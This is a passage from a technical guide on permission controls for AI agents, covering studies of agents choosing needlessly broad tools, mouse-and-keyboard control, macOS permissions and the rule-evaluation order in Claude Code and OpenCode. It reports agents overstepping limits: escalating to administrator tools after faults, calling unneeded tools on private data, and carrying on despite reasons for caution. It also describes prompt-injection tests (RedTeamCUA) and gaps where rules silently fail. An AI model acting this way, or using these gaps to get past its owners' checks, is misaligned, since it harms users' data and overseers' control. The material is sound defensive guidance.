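Agents mostly chose too broad a tool after a fault. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a broader tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Because the researchers caused the faults, the percentages don't measure how often an agent picks too broad a tool in ordinary use. They do show that an agent that picks suitable tools when everything is working may use administrator rights when a service is down, which is also when a mistake is likely to do more damage.

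Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from choosing broader tools. After one such method, a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour on a separate benchmark fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A Ministral model's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is unsurprising, since the user's request was harmless and the model was allowed to use all six tools.

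Yang and colleagues told models in the prompt to prefer narrow tools and to try others at the same level before moving up. This helped somewhat, but the effect weakened once calls began to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. They showed models worked examples of cautious choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of using a broader tool fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a version of Qwen3-4B built for reasoning reached 18.9%, with little loss on general tests. The best of the three models they trained still used a broader tool in about one scenario in five.

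An agent can exceed a request by choosing a needlessly broad tool or by calling extra tools. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests across eight fields that involve private data, with six tools in each field. For example, a banking agent asked for an account balance needs one call, but it may also fetch the transaction history and card details. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that the literal words of each request required. The score is the number of tools a model called divided by the number in that set, so a score of 2 means that the model called twice as many tools as it needed.

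Every model scored above 1 on average, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed the most tools it needed, which makes its low score less impressive. The wording of the request mattered most. For the same task, models stayed very close to the minimum when the request was precise and called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague.

The standard is strict, and some users want the extra information. People who reviewed 340 of the unnecessary calls judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For vague requests, the unwanted share fell to 63.9%. A permission layer that refused everything beyond the literal request would therefore block some calls that people want, but many more that they don't.

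The team tried five changes to the prompt. Telling the model exactly which tools it was allowed to use lowered the score to 0.96, and the model still called 95% of the tools it needed. Asking it to restate the user's intention did not help. Letting it ask for clarification lowered the score to 1.09, but the model then called only 74% of the needed tools, partly because the test counted a question as a failure to act. The results for the other two prompts were in between.

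A second approach, SelfAudit, has the model justify each planned call from the user's words and then drop the calls it cannot justify. On the less precise requests, across four models, the full procedure cut the score from 2.28 to 1.68 and reduced access to unneeded personal data by 43%. The share of needed tools that the models called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Nearly all of the reduction in the score came from dropping calls. Justification alone raised the score to 2.42, which suggests that a harness should not treat a model's stated reason for a call as grounds to approve it.

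### Removing tools a task does not need

Both studies suggest the same remedy, which is to withhold the broader tools. If the harness offers only the three narrow tools in one of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the model has no broader tool to switch to, however many times a call fails, and any of the three can finish the task once the fault clears. This works for both weak and strong models, without retraining.

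In Claude Code, a deny rule with a bare tool name, such as `Bash`, hides the tool from the model. A narrower rule, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool available but blocks matching calls. Zed separates these two functions. Its profiles determine which tools are available, and its permissions determine whether a call to an available tool runs, needs the user's approval or is blocked.

In OverAct, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of available tools while keeping the requests the same. Unnecessary calls increased between 4 and 24 tools and then levelled off, with a score of 1.97 at 24 tools and 2.00 at 36. By that measure, cutting a collection of 48 tools in half would barely reduce unnecessary calls, and the benefit comes from getting down to a handful. Removing a dangerous tool is still worthwhile, whatever the total.

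The study also qualifies the advice that an allow-list need only cover a person's ordinary work. When the researchers added spare tools to the exact list, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. A general list still keeps the agent away from tools nobody has considered, but the agent will make unnecessary calls to tools on the list. Fitting the list exactly to every request isn't practical, because someone would have to know the right tools in advance. A few profiles for recurring kinds of work are a reasonable compromise. A scheduling profile, for example, could include the calendar and contacts but leave out files, the shell and payments.

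Some tasks need a risky combination of tools, so removing one isn't an option. An agent that cancels Thursday's meeting and writes to the guests needs a way to send messages and access to the calendar, which contains private entries and invitations from strangers. The email tool has to stay, so its row in the inventory needs a rule that requires a person to approve each message before it is sent.

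## Why permission rules miss mouse and keyboard control

Suppose the owner of the ten-tool agent uses the inventory to write rules for the calendar, email and payment tools. The agent now needs approval before it deletes a meeting through the calendar tool. But if the user's calendar application is open on the desktop, the agent can delete the same meeting with the mouse, and none of the new rules applies. Mouse and keyboard control lets the agent do much of what it can do with the other tools, but gives the permission layer far less information to examine.

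### From a screenshot to a deleted meeting

The user asks the agent to cancel Thursday's planning meeting. The model usually begins by requesting a screenshot, since it has no information yet about what is on the screen. The harness captures one and often shrinks it to fit the model's limits on image size. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code shrinks a screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456 × 2234 pixels to about 1372 × 887.

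The model finds the meeting in the picture and works out where to click. In the format that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, its request looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01B",
  "name": "left_click",
  "toolset_name": "computer",
  "input": { "coordinate": [512, 742] }
}
```

The two numbers are a position in the screenshot, in pixels from its top left corner. The harness converts them to a position on the real screen, here about (1290, 1869), and asks the operating system to click there:

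```python
def run_click(call):
    x, y = call.input["coordinate"]
    os_click(x * scale, y * scale)   # scale = screen width / screenshot width
    return "OK"
```

The operating system delivers the click to whichever window is under that point. If the calendar's Delete button is there, the application deletes the meeting, using a login the user may have set up months ago. The model then requests another screenshot to check whether the meeting is gone. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness in this loop to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

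A model can also send several actions at once, such as a click, typing and a screenshot, for the harness to run in order. When developers have a person confirm consequential actions, Anthropic tells them to make that check before each action in the batch, because one batch can complete a multi-step task.

Some requests contain even less information than the click above. A click request may leave out the coordinates, in which case the click lands wherever the pointer already is. A typing request contains the text but not its destination, which is whatever has keyboard focus. A request to press Return contains only the name of the key, not the state of the screen, which determines whether Return starts a new line in a document, sends a message or confirms a deletion.

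### What each kind of rule can match

Permission rules for coding agents mostly concern files, commands and network addresses. In Codex, for example, OpenAI lets users write rules for file paths, network domains and the opening words of shell commands. A deletion made with the mouse contains none of these:

| Kind of rule | What it matches | What the click gives it |
|---|---|---|
| File rule | A path | Nothing. The calendar application updates its own files |
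| Shell rule | The text of a command | Nothing. No shell runs |
| Web rule | An address or domain | Nothing. The application contacts its provider itself |
| Rule for the calendar tool | The tool's name | Nothing. The request names `left_click` |

A rule about coordinates wouldn't help either. The Delete button moves when the user moves the window, and a different application may be at the same point a minute later. The sample check in Anthropic's documentation tests only whether a click falls within the display. A rule could examine typed text, but the same words may be a search term in one window and a command in another.

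A rule that names the click tool does match, but it treats every button in every application the same way. If it allows clicks, the agent may close a dialog box and may also send an email. If it denies them, the agent can't use the desktop. If it requires approval, the person must decide about a point on the screen, which they can't do sensibly without seeing what is there and knowing what the agent intends.

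Vendors acknowledge how much desktop control overlaps with tools that other rules govern. When Claude asks to control certain applications, Claude Code warns the user that approving a terminal or code editor is equivalent to granting shell access, and that approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets Claude read or write any file. Claude Code also limits what Claude can do in some kinds of application. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the feature in the Codex app can't operate terminal applications or Codex itself, because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies.

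The order in which an agent chooses its tools can make the gap worse. Anthropic says that Claude tries the most precise tool first, which means an MCP server if the service has one, then the shell, then the browser, and computer use only if none of those applies. Someone who removes the calendar tool to protect the calendar may therefore leave the screen as the next way to do the task. The agent may then use the screen without trying to evade the restriction, because it is the only remaining tool that seems able to do the job. Whoever removes a tool should check whether the agent can still reach the same service through the desktop.

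### Rules older than the tool

Claude Code includes computer use as a built-in MCP server. The server is off until the user enables it from a menu, and then it stays on for that project. Anthropic's setup steps are to enable the server and grant two macOS permissions. They don't include reviewing the permission rules, so rules someone wrote when the agent only edited code stay the same.

Some lists mention computer use but treat it as a single tool. In earlier versions of Anthropic's computer use, every request used the tool name `computer` and specified the action in a separate field. A rule that checked only the name therefore treated taking a screenshot and pressing a button the same way. The version dated August 2026 divides the tool into 17 named members, including `screenshot`, `scroll`, `left_click` and `type`. A harness can now let the agent look at the screen freely and require approval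 for every click. But a rule for `left_click` still applies to every button in every application.

Upgrading to the new version can open a gap because the word `computer` has moved from the `name` field to a new `toolset_name` field. If a harness checks only `name`, an existing rule denying `computer` will match nothing after the upgrade. Under default-allow, this silently lifts the ban, while under default-deny the agent still cannot click.

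Anthropic tells developers to identify a computer action by both fields, because another tool in the same session may share a member's name. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, also has `screenshot` and `key`. Later versions may also add members, and a harness whose rules list the current 17 won't name the new ones.

OpenAI made a comparable change. Its preview version returned one action per call, and the current version returns a list of actions. A permission check written for the preview and never revised might examine only the first action.

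### Ambient authority

The calendar application deletes the meeting because a click reached its Delete button while the user was logged in. It does not check who wanted the click. Security engineers call this kind of power ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system permits the operation because of who is running the program. Most desktop software relies on ambient authority. When a program opens a file, it supplies the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the user who started the program may open that file, but not whether the user wanted it opened for this purpose.

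Some systems instead give a program a separate token for each thing it may use. An agent could then hold a token for Thursday's meeting and nothing else. A mouse click carries no token, so it acts with all the access the application under the pointer has.

An ordinary application generally can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, because both reach it as input events. Websites generally can't tell them apart either. OpenAI warns that if Codex uses a browser where the user is signed in, sites may treat its clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. If the agent deletes a meeting, the calendar provider's records will probably show that the user deleted it.

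This matters most when someone else's text prompted the click. A stranger who sends an invitation has no authority over the recipient's calendar. But if the invitation contains a hidden instruction and the model follows it, the model clicks with the user's full authority. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone has misled into using its authority on their behalf.

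The harness is the best place to intervene because the click is still a tool call there, identifiable as a model's request. The harness can also combine the request with other information, such as which application is in front. Once the operating system has delivered the click, the application has no record that a model requested it.

### The macOS permissions

macOS does check whether a program may control other programs. On a Mac, a harness needs two permissions before it can offer computer use. Accessibility lets it click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording lets it see the screen. Apple designed the Accessibility permission for assistive software, such as programs that help people who can't use a mouse, which needs to work in every application.

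These permissions authorise a program to control the desktop. They don't determine which actions the model may take with it, though users can easily mistake them for limits on the agent. OpenAI states that the macOS permissions are separate from the approvals in Codex that determine which applications Codex may use. After the user grants the permissions, macOS treats a click the user requested the same as one caused by a hidden instruction, because both come from a program with permission to click.

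The permissions also cover more than mouse and keyboard control. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that an app granted this access also gets access to the user's contacts, calendar and other information. So a person who lets an agent click, but gives it no calendar tool, has still given the program that runs the agent access to their calendar.

macOS 27 replaced Accessibility with a setting called Device Control and Data Access. According to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, an app with this one setting in version 27.2 can handle the user's email, change their contacts and photos, see what they type and which websites they visit, capture the screen and operate other apps.

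A permission can also cover more programs than the user intended. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that macOS treats a graphical application as responsible for each running process and checks that application's permissions. For most command-line tools, that application is Terminal. Claude Code is a command-line tool, so Anthropic's troubleshooting advice tells users to check that their terminal app is on the Screen Recording list. A user who turns on Screen Recording so that Claude can see a window therefore turns it on for the terminal and the other tools they run there.

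Apple is making the controls more specific. Version 27.3, which was in testing in November 2026, splits the setting into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for apps that automate other apps. Under the override, a user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access, and that a new indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Existing permissions remain valid, however, so an agent that already has full access keeps it until the user changes the setting.

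Company administrators have less control over these permissions than they used to. In the Apple developer forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, makers of security software reported that test versions of macOS 27 disrupted the way administrators had granted Accessibility to programs on company Macs without asking staff. An Apple engineer replied that the change was deliberate and that Apple wants the user to be in control. The change protects employees from software they did not choose, but it also means that a company's policy on agents should not depend on a switch that each employee can turn on or off.

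Even the new settings grant permission only for whole applications. A user who lets an agent control the calendar so that it can delete Thursday's meeting has also let it delete every other meeting. Allowing one deletion and blocking the others requires a check on each action, which macOS leaves to the harness.

Shivam (2026) makes a similar point about Full Disk Access in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*. Apple created that permission for software such as backup programs, which copy files. An agent with the same permission may do much more with it, because it can read the files, interpret them and act on what it finds.

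### Outside the sandbox and the review pane

A sandbox may also cover less than an agent's user assumes. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox applies to the shell tool, whereas computer use runs on the user's actual desktop with access to the apps they approve. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* likewise states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

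The same division exists in Codex. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that limit which files and network destinations local commands can reach. These limits apply to commands that Codex runs, but a calendar or word processor that the user started is a separate program with its own access. OpenAI says that file edits and shell commands still follow the sandbox settings while computer use is on, and warns that computer use can affect applications and system settings outside the project folder. The read-only setting therefore restricts Codex's own file edits and commands, but it may not stop an application from saving a document after Codex clicks in it.

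An approved application can also open one that the user hasn't approved. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email program that opens in Chrome, which the user never gave Claude permission to use. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. The browser then contacts a website without any call to the agent's web tool, so a web rule doesn't apply.

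Changes made through the screen are harder to find afterwards. Codex shows what the agent has changed in a review pane, and many people rely on it to catch mistakes. OpenAI says that changes made through desktop apps may not appear there until they are on disk and the project tracks them. A calendar meeting isn't a file in the project, so by that description its deletion would never appear. The owner of the harness needs a separate log of desktop actions, preferably with screenshots, because a reviewer could learn very little from a list of coordinates.

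### How computer-use agents behave in safety tests

In 2025, two research teams tested what these agents do when a planted instruction or a flaw in the task should make them stop.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to planted instructions. They combined a virtual machine running a desktop with working copies of web platforms and wrote 864 test cases. In each one, the agent had an ordinary task, and content it would come across contained an instruction to do something harmful. Most tests started the agent at this content, so that trouble navigating wouldn't hide how it responded to the instruction.

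The attack succeeded in 42.9% of cases against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator, the most resistant system. Agents attempted the harmful task much more often, in up to 92.5% of cases, and often failed only because they were not capable enough to complete it. In a smaller set of tests that ran from the beginning of the task, Claude Opus 4, a newer model, carried out the harmful instruction 48% of the time.

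*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 90 desktop tasks with no attacker. Each task contained a reason for caution, such as an ambiguous request, a contradictory goal, or context that made a harmless-sounding request harmful. Across nine leading models, the agents carried on anyway 80.8% of the time on average. Prompting them to be more careful lowered the rate, but a substantial risk remained.

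Both teams wrote their cases to provoke failures, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail in normal use. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones they tested, and vendors have added defences. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers on what the tool returns, including screenshots, and steers the model to check with the user when a classifier flags a suspected instruction. But Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, and that developers should still isolate it from sensitive data and actions. The tests show that a harness can't leave the decision about each click to the model.

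### Whether slowness and supervision make the gap harmless

A reasonable objection is that computer use is too clumsy to worry about, since it is slow, makes mistakes, and has a user at the screen who can stop it. The vendors agree with much of this. Anthropic says that getting messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while working through Slack on the screen takes much longer and is more error-prone, and it advises developers to use computer use where speed isn't critical. Claude tries other tools before the screen, so most tool calls in a typical session will not be clicks.

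An agent's slowness protects the user only if the harmful action is slow too. An agent may take several minutes to find the right window, but the deletion takes one click. Batching actions leaves the user even less time to intervene, because the harness can run a click, some typing and a confirming keystroke without returning to the model between them.

Errors with the mouse can also cause harm. If a model asks the calendar tool to delete an event using an identifier that doesn't exist, the tool normally returns an error, whereas a click in the wrong place usually hits something else. Anthropic's troubleshooting table includes clicks that miss small targets and clicks on the wrong one of several similar elements nearby, and a calendar is a grid of similar boxes. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action has succeeded without checking the result. But in *RedTeamCUA*, many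 attempted attacks failed because the models lacked skill, so better models that were no more cautious would complete more of them.

The claim that the user is watching was truer of early products. Claude Code's command-line version still fits that description fairly well. It hides unapproved applications, shows a notification while Claude is in control, and lets the user stop Claude by pressing Escape. In Cowork, on macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows by default so that people can do other things. Anthropic says Claude keeps working while the user steps away, provided the computer is on.

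Codex goes further with an optional feature called locked use. A person can start a task from another device after their Mac has locked, and Codex temporarily unlocks the machine to use its applications. Meanwhile, it covers every display, and it locks the Mac again if it detects local keyboard or mouse input. These precautions protect the desktop from passers-by, but covering the displays also prevents anyone in the room from seeing what the agent is clicking.

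People who are present may not want constant reminders either. Help Net Security reports that early testers of macOS 27.3 complained about a new indicator that stays in the menu bar, with no way to dismiss it, while an app uses system-level control. One called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved. Approval requests can also fail. Participants in Yan's simulation approved most of the requests that went beyond the task, even though those requests described the action in words. A person who glances at a moving pointer has less information than that.

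How much supervision helps therefore depends on how closely someone is watching, which the harness can't measure. It can detect whether a session is interactive, though. Claude Code disables computer use in non-interactive sessions, so a session that a script starts overnight has no mouse or keyboard control, whatever its permission rules.

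## How coding agents turn rules into a decision

Whether an agent may click depends on its permission rules and the order in which the harness checks them. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, use different orders, so the same rule list can produce different decisions.

To compare them, suppose the ten-tool agent gets its mouse and keyboard control from an MCP server called "desktop". Claude Code names the click tool `mcp__desktop__left_click`, and OpenCode names it `desktop_left_click`. The agent uses the rules from the earlier example, which cover seven of its tools but not the click tool.

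Rules for Claude Code's own computer use begin with `mcp__computer-use__` and work the same way. Computer use also has a separate approval for each application, which this example leaves out.

### Claude Code's six steps

In a Claude Code settings file, the rules look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Read", "Grep", "WebSearch"],
    "ask":   ["Write", "Edit", "Bash", "WebFetch"]
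  }
}
```

Anthropic lists six steps for deciding whether to allow a tool call: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and a callback. A hook is a program that the owner registers to run at a set moment, here before each tool call. The callback, `canUseTool`, is a function that developers write when they build on the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for making other agents with the same harness. It decides any call the earlier steps left unresolved, often by prompting a person for approval. In the terminal, the permission prompt does this instead.

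```python
def claude_code(call):
    hook = run_hooks(call)
    if hook == "deny" or matches(call, deny_rules):
        return "deny"
    if matches(call, ask_rules):
        return person(call)
    if mode == "bypassPermissions":
        return "allow"
    if mode == "acceptEdits" and edits_project_file(call):
        return "allow"
    if hook == "allow" or matches(call, allow_rules) or needs_no_approval(call):
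        return "allow"
    return person(call)

def person(call):
    return "deny" if mode == "dontAsk" else ask_person(call)
```

The pseudocode omits plan mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and auto mode, which uses a classifier. It also omits a few actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting the user's home directory.

A hook can block a call outright at the first step. If it approves the call, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules, so a faulty hook can't override a deny rule.

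The `canUseTool` callback comes last, so it never receives a call that an earlier step approved. A check on mouse clicks written there doesn't run in `bypassPermissions` mode, or for any click that an allow rule covers. Anthropic advises putting such checks in a hook, which runs for those calls too.

### Why a narrow allow can't reopen a broad deny

If a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud, and a developer allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses the listing command. It checks deny rules first and stops at the first match, and Anthropic states that a more specific rule gets no priority. For the same reason, a broad ask rule still prompts when a narrower allow rule matches the call.

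This makes a deny rule easy to reason about. Anyone who reads `Bash(aws *)` in the deny list knows that nothing in the allow list weakens it. But the company can't write "everything except this" by combining a deny rule with an allow rule. It has to either replace the broad deny with narrower ones, which may miss a command, or write a hook that refuses every `aws` command except the listing one. File path rules allow limited exceptions, but only to deny or ask rules from the same source.

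### A list of allowed tools is not an allow-list

None of the seven-tool rules matches the click, so the permission mode determines the result. With no hooks configured, the call goes through the steps like this:

| Step | `default` (Manual) | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | None | None | None |
| Deny rules | No match | No match | No match |
| Ask rules | No match | No match | No match |
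| Permission mode | Passes the call on | Passes the call on | Approves it |
| Allow rules | No match | No match | Not reached |
| Callback or prompt | Asks a person | Skipped, so the call fails | Not reached |
| **Verdict** | **Ask** | **Deny** | **Allow** |

The allow list is the same in all three columns. It exempts three tools from approval and has no effect on the others. The Agent SDK calls this list `allowed_tools`, which can suggest that the agent may use only the listed tools. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that setting it to `["Read"]` in `bypassPermissions` mode still lets the agent run commands and edit files.

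Explicit ask rules still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode. Of the ten tools, the three allowed ones run, the four with ask rules wait for a person's approval, and the calendar, email and mouse run without approval. The mode therefore removes the prompt for exactly the tools that nobody wrote a rule for. If the owner had left out the ask rules and relied on Manual mode to prompt for edits and commands, those would run without approval too.

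The owner has to combine the list with `dontAsk` to turn it into an allow-list. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a recipe for automated test runs that allows only `Bash(npm test)` and `Read` and uses `dontAsk` for the rest. In another coding agent, CodeBuddy, `dontAsk` changes a final verdict of "ask" to "deny", according to its documentation, *Permission Rules*. Claude Code's mode has the same effect, including on explicit ask rules. In the ten-tool example, `dontAsk` blocks the mouse, calendar and email, but also every edit and command, because edits and commands have "ask" rules. The owner has to move the edit and command tools to the allow list or do without them.

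Even `dontAsk` leaves some tools available that no rule names. Calls that need no approval in Manual mode still run, including file reads inside the working directory and calls to `Agent`, which starts subagents. These calls also include `CronCreate` and `RemoteTrigger`, which run unless a deny rule names them.

### Refusing unnamed tools while still asking about others

An owner at the keyboard may want Claude Code to ask about edits and commands but refuse anything unnamed. No permission mode does this. A deny rule for `*` doesn't work either, since it matches the seven named tools as well and no allow rule can bring them back. A hook can do it:

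```python
import json, sys

NAMED = {"Read", "Grep", "WebSearch", "Write", "Edit", "Bash", "WebFetch"}
call = json.load(sys.stdin)

if call["tool_name"] not in NAMED:
    print("Blocked by the owner's tool list. The action did not run.",
          file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

Claude Code runs this script before each tool call and treats exit code 2 as a refusal. It now refuses the click at the first step in all three modes, along with `CronCreate` and a payments tool that an MCP server adds next month. The seven named tools pass to the later steps, where three run and four wait because the ask rules still produce a prompt. These results match the default-deny row of the earlier ten-tool table.

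The owner now has two lists to maintain, the rules and the names in the script. If they add a tool to the rules but forget the script, Claude Code refuses the tool and they soon find out. More seriously, the script protects nothing if it fails to load, so they should check that it refuses a tool it doesn't list before relying on it. An installed mod that can override a deny rule can also approve a call that a hook blocked.

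### How rules from several files combine

Claude Code can read rules from several places at once. Anthropic ranks them from highest to lowest as managed settings, which an organisation deploys, then settings given on the command line, the user's local file for the project, the project's shared file, and the user's personal file. Single values and lists combine differently:

```python
deny  = every deny rule from every file
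ask   = every ask rule from every file
allow = every allow rule from every file
mode  = the value in the highest-ranked file that sets one
```

Because the lists merge, a file's rank doesn't affect its rules. A deny rule in either a user's personal file or the project's shared file blocks a call that the other file allows. An allow rule also counts wherever it comes from, so one careless entry in any file permits the call unless a deny or ask rule stops it. An organisation can prevent this with the managed setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes its own rules the only ones that count.

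Claude Code applies the allow rules in a repository's shared project file only after the user accepts a dialog that asks whether to trust the folder and lists what the rules would permit. Deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

The permission mode is a single value, so it comes from the highest-ranking file that sets it. If a user sets `dontAsk` in their personal file to get default-deny, then opens a repository whose shared file sets `acceptEdits`, the session starts in `acceptEdits` because the shared file ranks higher. A click that no rule names then leads to a prompt instead of a refusal.

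Anthropic doesn't let a repository's files turn on `auto` or `bypassPermissions`. If the shared file sets `bypassPermissions`, the session starts in Manual mode. If it sets `auto`, Claude Code ignores it and, according to Anthropic, uses the built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal file. In recent versions, the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions is auto mode. So even if the user's file sets `dontAsk`, the session starts in auto mode, and a classifier decides whether to allow the click.

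The user can fix both problems by starting the session with `--permission-mode dontAsk`, which overrides the files, or an administrator can set the mode in managed settings. The hook from the previous section also works, because it blocks the click in every mode.

Users also add rules during ordinary use. When a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code usually saves an allow rule in the project's local settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it came from, so it is a better guide than any single settings file. The user also has to check the mode, which the status bar shows.

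### OpenCode's ordered rules

OpenCode's version 2 keeps its rules in one ordered list. Each rule names an action, a resource such as a path or a command, and an effect of allow, ask or deny. According to OpenCode's documentation, the last rule that matches a call determines the result. If no rule matches, OpenCode asks.

```python
def opencode(call):
    effects = [effect_on(call.action, r) for r in call.resources]
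    if "deny" in effects:
        return "deny"
    if "ask" in effects:
        return ask_person(call)
    return "allow"
```

def effect_on(action, resource):
    effect = "ask"                          # if nothing matches
    for rule in base_policy + shipped_agent_rules + user_rules + agent_rules:
        if rule.matches(action, resource):
            effect = rule.effect            # a later match replaces an earlier one
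    if effect == "ask" and saved_approval(action, resource):
        effect = "allow"
    if policy_denies(action, resource):
        effect = "deny"
    return effect
```

One call can involve several resources, such as a patch that changes three files, and OpenCode applies the strictest result. Saved approvals are the answers users have marked "allow always". Policies are a separate list that can block a call after everything else has approved it, but can never permit one.

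OpenCode effectively allows tool calls by default. Its permission engine asks for approval when no rule matches a call, but this never happens because every agent starts with a base policy, placed before the user's rules, whose first rule allows every action on every resource. The rest of the base policy requires approval to read most `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys.

The ten-tool rules look like this in OpenCode, where the `edit` action covers both writing and editing:

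```json
{
  "permissions": [
    { "action": "read",      "resource": "*", "effect": "allow" },
    { "action": "grep",      "resource": "*", "effect": "allow" },
    { "action": "websearch", "resource": "*", "effect": "allow" },
    { "action": "edit",      "resource": "*", "effect": "ask" },
    { "action": "shell",     "resource": "*", "effect": "ask" },
    { "action": "webfetch",  "resource": "*", "effect": "ask" }
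  ]
}
```

In a second configuration, the owner inserts one line at the top of this list, `{ "action": "*", "resource": "*", "effect": "deny" }`. The click then goes through the layers as follows, in a session with OpenCode's `build` agent:

| Layer | Six rules as written | With the deny line on top |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Ask | Ask |
| Base policy | Allow, from its first rule | Allow, from its first rule |
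| Rules of the `build` agent | No match, still allow | No match, still allow |
| User's rules | No match, still allow | Deny, from the new line |
| Rules for a particular agent | None | None |
| Saved approvals | Not needed | Can't override a deny |
| Policies | None | None |
| **Verdict** | **Allow** | **Deny** |

With the six rules alone, the agent clicks without asking, and it can also send email and change the calendar. The extra line denies every action by default, but the six rules below it override the deny for the actions they match, so three tools run, four wait for approval and three fail. OpenCode gets this result with one line, while Claude Code needs a hook.

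The line also blocks actions the owner may not have thought about. The agent can no longer ask the user questions through `question`, use skills or run subagents. It also can't access files outside the project, because OpenCode checks that as a separate action called `external_directory`. The owner will notice these refusals and can add a rule for each action the agent needs.

The first of the six rules, which allows all file reads, also removes the approval prompt for `.env` files. The base policy already allows nearly everything but has separate rules for `.env` files, and the new rule overrides them because it comes later and matches the same files. The agent can then read passwords without approval, although the owner thought the rule only restated a permission it already had. Deleting the rule restores the prompt. In the configuration with the deny line on top, the owner has to keep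 the read rule and add a rule for `.env` files below it.

### Which order makes mistakes visible

A third scheme gives priority to the most specific rule. Datasette, a program for publishing and exploring databases, works this way. According to Datasette's *How permissions are resolved*, a rule for one table outranks a rule for the database that contains it, which outranks a rule for the whole installation. Datasette is not an AI agent, but its scheme is what many people expect when they write an exception. The two `aws` rules show how the schemes differ:

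| Scheme | Deny all `aws`, then allow `aws s3 ls` | Allow `aws s3 ls`, then deny all `aws` |
|---|---|---|
| Deny before allow (Claude Code) | Listing refused | Listing refused |
| Last match wins (OpenCode) | Listing runs | Listing refused |
| Most specific wins | Listing runs | Listing runs |

Ranking by specificity works for Datasette because every table belongs to one database, so any two matching rules have a clear order. Command patterns have no such order. For example, `git * main` and `git push *` both match `git push origin main`, and neither is narrower than the other. A harness that ranked command patterns by specificity would need a tie-breaking rule, and its users would need to know it.

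When deny rules are checked before allow rules, the usual mistake is a deny rule that covers too much, and somebody notices the refusals. When the last matching rule wins, the effect of a misplaced rule depends on its action. Suppose an OpenCode user denies `git push *` and then adds a rule below it that covers all shell commands. If the new rule is set to "ask", the user starts to see prompts for a command they had banned, and may realise what happened. If it is set to "allow", the agent pushes code without a prompt or any other sign that the ban no longer applies.

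OpenCode users can avoid this by writing rules from broadest to narrowest and putting refusals that must always hold in a policy. Rules from a repository's configuration can override a user's own, so an organisation can also use a policy to block something that a repository would allow.

Claude Code can also fail silently. It warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names a tool it doesn't know, which catches most typing errors. But the check skips names that contain an underscore, and every MCP tool name has one. If the owner types `mcp__destkop__*` in a deny rule, the rule matches nothing and Claude Code gives no warning. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can then click freely. `dontAsk` mode blocks the click anyway. If the owner misspells an allow rule in that mode, Claude Code refuses the tool, and the owner finds the error when the tool fails.

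Claude Code also skips any rule in a settings file that adds parentheses to an MCP tool's name, even a deny rule. A rule meant to block only certain arguments to the desktop server's typing tool therefore has no effect. Claude Code lists skipped rules in a dialog when an interactive session starts. A scripted run shows no dialog, so the owner has to run `claude doctor` to find them.

### Wildcards in allow and deny rules

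Claude Code ignores `*` and `mcp__*` as allow rules because they would also cover tools that don't exist yet, but it accepts both as deny or ask rules. When it ignores an allow rule, the permission mode determines what happens to the call, so ignoring the rule prevents a blanket approval but doesn't cause a refusal.

The same caution applies to ambiguous names. If a server is called "reports__v2", the rule `mcp__reports` could refer to that server or to another called "reports". Claude Code applies the rule to both servers if it is a deny or ask rule, but only to "reports" if it is an allow rule. Claude Code also lets deny and ask rules match a single argument of a built-in tool, such as the model that a subagent uses, but doesn't let allow rules do so, since one acceptable argument doesn't show that the whole call is safe.

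When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a blanket `Bash(*)` or any rule that approves subagents, because the calls they allow would skip the classifier. It restores the rules when the session leaves auto mode.

OpenCode uses the same wildcards for every effect, which its base policy requires because the first rule is a wildcard allow. When a user chooses "allow always", some tools propose broad patterns, which may include `*`, so the documentation advises users to review them.

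### Reading the effective default

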